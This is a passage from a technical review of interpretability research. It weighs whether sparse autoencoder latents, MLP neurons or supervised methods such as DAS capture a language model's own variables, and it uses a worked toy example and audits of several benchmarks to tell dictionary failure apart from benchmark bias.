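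A latent can also be active at the right time and have no effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, by Guo, Li and Chen, gives a small example of this. It is similar to Makelov and colleagues' toy network, where a disconnected value predicts the output perfectly but doesn't affect it.

They prove a more general result about interventions that push an activation in a direction along which the activations from ordinary prompts never differ. Two models could give identical outputs on every prompt and still respond differently to such a push. Within a broad class of models, therefore, no statistic computed from the prompts' activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the push's effect.

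In an example chosen after the main analysis as an illustration, Gemma-2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though this changed the activation less.

Guo and colleagues then tested four pairs of models and SAEs, including Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A linear probe correctly predicted the direction of the change for only 17% to 35% of the latents they removed, while a prediction from the model's own gradients was right for 91% to 97%. The probe looks somewhat weaker here than it is, because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for latents that were active only earlier in the prompt, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

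The gradient method needs one backward pass per prompt and works for any output a researcher wants to study. It could rank all the latents in a dictionary by estimated effect without a list of human concepts, so it is a better test of the third premise than reading the texts that activate them. The estimate holds for small changes but failed for most latents when the researchers raised them to five times their highest observed value.

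### The neurons themselves

Some researchers now propose going back to parts that the network already has. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual MLP neurons are mostly understandable and that the field misread the evidence against them. The "neurons" that scored higher than latents in *MIB* are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so those scores don't support this proposal.

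MLP neurons are strong candidates for the model's own parts, because the network processes each one separately and then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the residual stream. Finding them doesn't require training a second network, so the results can't depend on an SAE's seed, size or shape.

Researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range as separate "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main function and roughly another 7% have two related functions. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to neurons expanding from their first function to related ones during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

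Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how strongly a neuron must respond to count as active and on what counts as one job, and the essay calls itself a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two critical reactions. Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind CausalGym, considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

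Later work tested neurons by their effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated topics but has a single effect on the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

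Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They report this result in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, and concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

That model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, a writer using the name inneratom-ai questions how far the result extends. The writer tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold, so a larger model may be harder to follow even if its parts are clearer.

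A part of the mechanism is also not the same as a variable. Llama-3.1 uses 28 neurons to write the total when it counts months, and Pythia uses 18 neurons and an attention head to make verbs agree with their subjects. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. If a variable is what later computation depends on, it may be a sum over several neurons. A sparse dictionary could in principle find that sum as one direction, and this is a reason to keep training dictionaries even if every neuron has a clear function.

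### From "unsupervised" to "native"

Neurons also help separate two claims that the bias argument treats as one: that a set of coordinates belongs to the model, and that it should do well on named concepts. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. Neurons steered about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. So parts that undoubtedly belong to the network can do worse than a supervised method when people choose the concept. By the same reasoning, a dictionary's low score doesn't show that its latents are foreign to the model.

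Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels doesn't show that its latents are the model's own variables. It rules out one kind of human influence, since the SAE receives no labels for concepts such as country. But the training objective still favors whatever helps reconstruct the activations, and the designers still choose the encoder, the sparsity, the dictionary size and the training text. On present evidence, a latent that recurs across dictionaries probably reflects real structure in the activations, especially if its feature is common. Researchers still have to test, for each latent, whether later layers use that structure.

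The emphasis on common features makes the dictionaries' scores harder to excuse. Grammatical number is involved in almost every English sentence, and countries come up constantly in ordinary text. If the model has a separate feature for either, the theory most favorable to dictionaries predicts that a large one with the right sparsity should find it. But the theory assumes that features have comparable strengths, so a dictionary might still miss a feature that is common but weak, as number may be. A rare chess concept could easily be missing from a dictionary of ordinary size, but it could also easily be missing from a list of human labels.

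## How can dictionary failure be told apart from benchmark bias?

When a sparse dictionary scores well below DAS on a variable such as country, the scores alone don't show why. At least four things could produce the gap, and several may be true of the same variable:

1. The model doesn't use the named variable.
2. The model uses finer or joint variables, such as one feature for each combination of country and language.
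3. The model uses the named variable, but the dictionary missed it or distorted it.
4. The supervised method gained by fitting: its training found a swap that gives the right answers by a route the model doesn't normally use.

Each cause predicts something that researchers can check.

| Cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the variable | No label-free coordinates do well, and removing the supervised subspace barely affects the task |
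| The model uses finer or joint variables | The errors are systematic (the language changes along with the country), and the same latents do well if the edit can vary from pair to pair |
| The dictionary missed or distorted the variable | Neurons or other dictionaries do better, and replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions harms the task |
| The supervised method gained by fitting | The method also does well on an untrained model, or on a rule that no competent model would follow |

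The carry in Llama-3.1 fits the first and last rows, because removing the plane found by Sutter and colleagues hardly affected addition. The other variables are harder to match to a row.

Comparing neurons with latents is a simple way to test for benchmark bias. Neurons aren't trained to match human concepts, so a benchmark that favors human concepts should lower their scores as much as those of latents. Yet in Mueller and colleagues' results, neurons beat latents by about 7 points with the same labels and the same method of selecting coordinates. A general bias against label-free coordinates can't explain that gap, though a narrower bias against dictionaries that find joint features still could.

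### A perfect dictionary that scores 75%

Suppose a model represents two independent attributes, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model stores them as the joint features 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the value of A first. Every activation is a unit vector along one of four orthogonal directions, $d_{00}$, $d_{01}$, $d_{10}$ and $d_{11}$. A perfect dictionary has one latent for each direction.

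Later layers read the attributes linearly. If $x_{10}$ is the amount of the activation along $d_{10}$, and so on, they compute

$$\text{A-score} = x_{10} + x_{11} - x_{00} - x_{01}, \qquad \text{B-score} = x_{01} + x_{11} - x_{00} - x_{10}$$

A positive score means 1 and a negative score means 0. A score of zero is a tie, which counts as half right.

The task is to give A its value from a second input and leave B unchanged. Half of the questions ask about A and half about B. DBM has to pick one set of latents and swap that same set in every pair of inputs.

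Take 00 as the base and 11 as the second input, so that the right result is A = 1 and B = 0. Swapping all four latents turns the activation into $d_{11}$, which gets A right and B wrong. Swapping none gets B right and A wrong. Swapping only the latent for 11 gives $d_{00} + d_{11}$, a tie on both questions. Working through all 16 ordered pairs gives these scores:

| What the intervention swaps | Score |
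|---|---|
| No latents | 75% |
| Any one latent, or any three | 71.9% |
| Two latents with the same value of A, or of B | 71.9% |
| Two latents that differ in both (00 and 11, or 01 and 10) | 68.8% |
| All four latents | 75% |
| The linear direction for A | 100% |

The perfect dictionary can't beat doing nothing. DAS could find the direction in the last row, which is

$$u = \tfrac12\left(d_{10} + d_{11} - d_{00} - d_{01}\right)$$

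In the example, swapping along $u$ changes the activation from $d_{00}$ to $\tfrac12(d_{00} - d_{01} + d_{10} + d_{11})$. The A-score is then 1 and the B-score is −1, as required.

This activation never occurs naturally, because the model has only one joint feature active at a time. That doesn't matter if the readouts are linear, but suppose each feature affects later layers only when its value is above 0.75. After the swap, all four values are ½ or −½, so none has any effect and both questions end in a tie. The swap now works only when the two inputs already agree on A, and its score falls to 75%. The benchmark's penalty therefore depends on how later layers read the features. When they read A separately, DAS correctly identifies A as a variable the model uses, even though the dictionary correctly describes how the model stores it.

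Neurons can also beat the perfect dictionary here. Suppose the model has four neurons. The first is ½ when A is 1 and −½ when A is 0, the second does the same for B, the third is ½ when A and B are equal and −½ when they differ, and the fourth is always ½. The four joint directions are still at right angles, and swapping the first neuron scores 100%. Real neurons rarely line up so well with a named attribute, but the example shows that a dictionary isn't necessarily wrong just because neurons outscore its latents.

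If a researcher can choose which latents to swap for each pair, the perfect dictionary's score rises to 87.5%. The edit still fails when the inputs differ in both attributes, because it needs a latent (10, in the example) that isn't active in either input. If the second input differs from the base only in A, the score is 100%, because the edit turns off one latent and turns on another.

With such pairs, though, copying the whole activation also works, regardless of the dictionary. A useful test therefore has to measure how much of the activation the edit replaced. In this example, the edit replaced all of it. If the dictionary had separate latents for A and B, the edit would have replaced only one of the two active latents.

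### Tests that allow for other concepts

Makelov and colleagues built such a test in their study of GPT-2 Small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. They compared three kinds of dictionary: their labeled dictionary of average activations for each name and each order of the names; SAEs trained on 20,000 sentences of this one type, with 1,024 latents each; and general SAEs trained on web text, with 8,192 latents each.

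The labeled dictionary is a better reference here than DAS because it consists of averages that weren't trained to produce particular answers. If it does well, the kind of fitting that DAS allows can't be the reason.

Their first test uses no concepts at all. To check whether a dictionary's reconstructions are sufficient, they put them in place of the real activations and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. To check whether they are necessary, they removed the reconstructed part of each activation, left the error in place and added back the average activation. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as using the average alone. The score is

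$$1 - \frac{|m_{\text{average}} - m_{\text{removed}}|}{|m_{\text{average}} - m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right name. On ordinary sentences it is about 3.3. If it were 1.3 with average activations and 1.8 with the reconstructions removed, the score would be 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, and the missing quarter would reflect information that the dictionary had left in the error.

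The second test is the per-pair edit. For each sentence, Makelov and colleagues made another that differed only in the subject, the indirect object or their order. An algorithm then removed some of the first sentence's active latents and added some of the second's, up to a fixed total, to bring the first activation as close as possible to the second. It could choose different latents for each pair, and nobody had to interpret them. An edit succeeded if the model gave the same answer as it did when the researchers copied in the second sentence's activations. They also measured what share of the reconstruction the edit had removed.

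The third test checks whether people can describe the latents, without requiring one latent per name. A dictionary might represent "Mary" as a vector for female names plus a small correction. Replacing both vectors would change the name, even though neither has to point in the same direction as the labeled dictionary's vector for Mary. So Makelov and colleagues allowed descriptions that combine attributes ("the indirect object is Mary and comes first") or join up to 10 names (30 for the general SAEs). They scored each description by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

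| Test | Dictionary from labels | SAEs trained on these sentences | General SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions preserve the task | Well | Significantly worse, but not disastrously | Worse again |
| Latents changed in an edit | Two | Up to six, with success mainly on the order of the names | Often 32 or more |
| Latents people can describe | All, by construction | Many | Many of those active on these sentences |

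Edits with the labeled dictionary matched the full copy more than 80% of the time. Edits with the general SAEs sometimes failed even with 32 latents, and they often replaced nearly everything in the reconstruction. As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task while keeping their directions random. These did much worse than the ordinary task-trained SAEs and about as well as the general ones.

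The general dictionaries' latents were not meaningless, since their descriptions agreed with what earlier work had found about each attention head. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only the latents with an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them did much of the expected damage. Editing with the latents that best matched an attribute also worked nearly as well as editing with those the algorithm chose. The task-trained SAEs had therefore found parts of the mechanism, but not in a form that allowed clean edits.

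For this task, the results suggest dictionary failure rather than benchmark bias. The labeled dictionary's success shows that the model uses the named attributes, or something very close to them. The general SAEs did badly even with per-pair edits, which don't penalize joint features for failing to fit a single mask.

This result may not extend far. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune the SAEs exhaustively, and between 20% and 90% of the latents in the general SAEs were never or almost never active. The algorithm also chose latents by distance, so it could miss a small change with a large effect on the answer. Finally, people still chose which attributes to edit, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this may judge the SAEs by a standard that doesn't suit them.

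### Names that disappear and an order that splits

In one name mover head, the queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends) contain both the subject and the indirect object, and removing either name changes the model's preference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs had a latent for nearly every indirect object and for hardly any subjects. Makelov and colleagues tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, 100,000 training sentences and a wide range of sparsity penalties, but never found latents for more than 22 of the 216 subjects.

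They call this occlusion, and they suspected it happened because the vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer. To test this, they subtracted part of the indirect object's vector from every activation and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more subjects the SAEs found. The same thing happened with random vectors of the same lengths, though the effect weakened when the researchers accepted looser matches.

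Occlusion is the clearest case of a dictionary missing a variable. The model uses the subject's name and people can specify this variable, but a larger dictionary didn't help capture it. A similar effect might hide grammatical number.

The order of the names had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs often split it among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with the same order, and the groups had no clear meaning. SAEs with different seeds or training sentences produced groups that were more alike than chance would explain, so the split was not just an accident of one training run.

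A split latent is weak evidence that the model itself makes finer distinctions than "order", because SAE training can favor splitting even when the data has only two groups. Makelov and colleagues produced splitting in points they generated in two round clouds in 100 dimensions. An SAE with 1,000 suitably chosen random latents had a lower training loss than one with a single latent per cloud, at every sparsity penalty they tried. They also allow that the two-valued attribute may not belong to the best sparse description.

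### Planted variables

Another approach is to build a system whose variables are known, then see which methods recover them. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a program whose parts are known. It compares circuit-finding methods on these models and argues that a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on the best language models.

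Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model on sentences about indirect objects for the circuit part of their benchmark. They measured how well each method separated the true connections from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.81. Testing the connections one at a time by exact intervention scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random guesses, possibly because it required so much computation that the researchers used fewer examples. They could detect this failure only because the model had a planted answer to check against.

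Models with planted circuits could show whether DAS and dictionaries find a variable that is certainly present, but they would favor DAS. They are trained so that swapping chosen parts has the effects a program predicts, which is the property DAS looks for. People also wrote the variables, so these models can't show how a dictionary would do on concepts nobody had thought of. Each model runs only one program, so unlike a language model, it doesn't need to pack many unrelated features into the same activation.

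*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants features without building a model, by generating artificial activations, each with 768 numbers, from 16,384 known directions. About 34 directions are active at a time. Some features are much more common than others. About two thirds belong to trees, in which a specific feature ("golden retriever") can be active only if a more general one ("dog") is. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", are never active together.

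Matryoshka, the best of five SAE designs trained with 4,096 latents each, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest true feature. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The two averages may not cover quite the same features, but the SAEs clearly fell short in a setting made for them, where every feature is a straight direction. The difference can't come from human concepts, because the labels are the planted features themselves.

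Two other results bear on the causes of the gap. One SAE design, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its feature recovery got worse. In another test, stronger correlations between features improved the SAEs' reconstruction and slightly lowered their F1 scores. This agrees with earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated features into a single latent.

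That merging could easily affect country and language, which are strongly correlated. A dictionary might learn a joint latent for "Japan and Japanese" even if the model represents the two separately, so a joint latent doesn't prove that the model has a joint variable.

The synthetic data have their own biases. The features are linear by construction, and the researchers don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. They made the dictionaries narrower than the list of features because they believe real dictionaries are too, but this makes mixing more likely. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", aspects of real networks that they haven't thought to include. Because no later layers read the activations, the test can show that a dictionary missed a feature, but not whether a model would have used that feature.

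### Does a better dictionary get a better score?

Researchers can also use planted features to test the benchmarks themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, a test suite that Chanin helped Karvonen and colleagues develop. Chanin tested whether each measure gives the same score when repeated, distinguishes one SAE from another, and gives higher scores to dictionaries of higher true quality.

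Two measures, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, did badly. Karvonen and colleagues designed them to check whether a small group of latents contains a whole concept, since an edit can succeed by changing only a few of the latents involved. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender. It removes the latents most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets less accurate.

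Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations and added a perfect one, built from the true features. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on Spurious Correlation Removal, even at the metric's usual setting of 10 latents. With 500 latents, the rank correlation between this score and the accuracy of the SAEs' directions was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Targeted Probe Perturbation scores at 10 latents had almost no correlation with that accuracy. On a real model, both scores fell during training when computed by removing 500 latents.

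This is direct evidence that a benchmark can give a low score to a correct dictionary. But the concepts in that test were planted features, each with its own latent in the perfect dictionary, so a mismatch with human concepts can't explain the low score. A benchmark may therefore be biased simply because it is badly designed.

The audit also simulated human concepts that don't match the model's features. For example, a person might ask whether a character is the letter L, while the model has separate features for capital and lowercase L. Chanin built such concepts by joining two or three planted features with "and" and "or", then trained classifiers on a few latents to detect them. With 16 latents, the rank correlation between the classifiers' scores and the accuracy of the dictionaries' directions was 0.87, or 0.82 when the concepts included features too rare to expect the dictionaries to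 learn them. With one latent, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.55, respectively.

This benchmark still favored better dictionaries despite a moderate mismatch between concepts and features, provided it could combine several latents. DBM can combine latents too, which makes bias somewhat less plausible for localization. But detecting a concept is easier than swapping it. In the toy example, a classifier could detect A perfectly from two joint latents, while no fixed swap of those latents does better than leaving them unchanged.

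Chanin couldn't check the city questions from RAVEL in this way, because they need a real language model whose true features nobody knows. The audit could only measure how much their scores vary between runs. Over five runs with different seeds on one public dictionary for Gemma-2 2B, the final score averaged 0.706, and a difference of 0.004 between two single runs was reliable. The Cause score was much noisier, and differences below 0.075 could be chance.

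The final score is the average of Cause and Iso, so if it hardly moves while Cause goes up and down, Iso must be moving the other way. Different runs seem to trade off changing the country against preserving everything else differently, as expected if the available latents don't separate the two. This could happen because the model itself uses joint variables or because the dictionary merged separate ones.

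Only seven of 34 measures, including the final score, could confidently distinguish four similar variants of an SAE. The Cause score alone gave a different winner for each of three training seeds. The gap between dictionaries and DAS on cities is too large to dismiss as noise in the final score, but that doesn't show that the score measures the right thing.

### Concepts kept out of training

Researchers can also test a dictionary by checking whether it finds something they know about but kept out of its training. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tried this with the image model DINOv3 in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the model's activations for ordinary photographs. They then took a different set of photographs, in which people had marked objects such as persons and toilets, and looked for the latent that best matched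 each type of object.

They scored each match by average precision, which is 1 if a latent is always more active on the right parts of the images than on any others. The mean was 0.224 for a basic SAE, 0.093 for principal components and 0.031 for a method that sorts activations into clusters. A newer SAE design reached 0.389. The basic SAE had more chances of a good match than principal components did, because it had 16,384 latents and there were at most 1,024 components. But the clustering method also had 16,384 groups, and it scored lowest.

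On photographs of fish, SAEs recovered ten body parts with a mean score of 0.543, doing better on parts that cover more of the images. On butterflies, the researchers ranked latents by how well they separated two nearly identical-looking subspecies. An expert then examined the top five latents for each of three such pairs. The top-ranked latent for every pair corresponded to a known distinguishing trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing, as did 60% to 100% of the top five.

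These results show that training without labels can recover concepts that people recognize. If they carry over to language models, it becomes harder to excuse a low score on country by saying that dictionaries naturally find other things. But the withheld concepts are still human ones, so a latent that tracked a real trait unknown to biologists would get no credit until someone checked the butterflies for that trait. The researchers also did not test whether the image model uses the latents, so a dictionary could do well here and still fail at interchange interventions.

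### A test on the same cities

Researchers could apply several of these ideas to the city questions with the public dictionaries. Using only questions about the country, they could first swap every latent for Paris with Tokyo's and compare the result with a swap of the whole activation. Any shortfall in the latent swap would come from information the dictionary failed to rebuild.

Researchers could train DAS on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations. If DAS changed a city's country but not its language, the reconstructions would have preserved the information, and the problem would be how the latents divide it up. To estimate how much DAS gains by fitting, researchers could train it on a rule that no competent model should follow, such as one in which a city's language determines its continent.

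Researchers could next try per-pair edits with cities that share a language, like Madrid and Mexico City. If replacing a few latents changed the country in these pairs, but no single mask worked for all pairs, the dictionary would probably have joint latents for country and language. The model might have joint variables too, or the dictionary might have merged two separate ones because they are correlated. To tell which, researchers would have to study the later layers, as Makelov and colleagues did with the name mover head, and check whether they respond to the country separately from the language.
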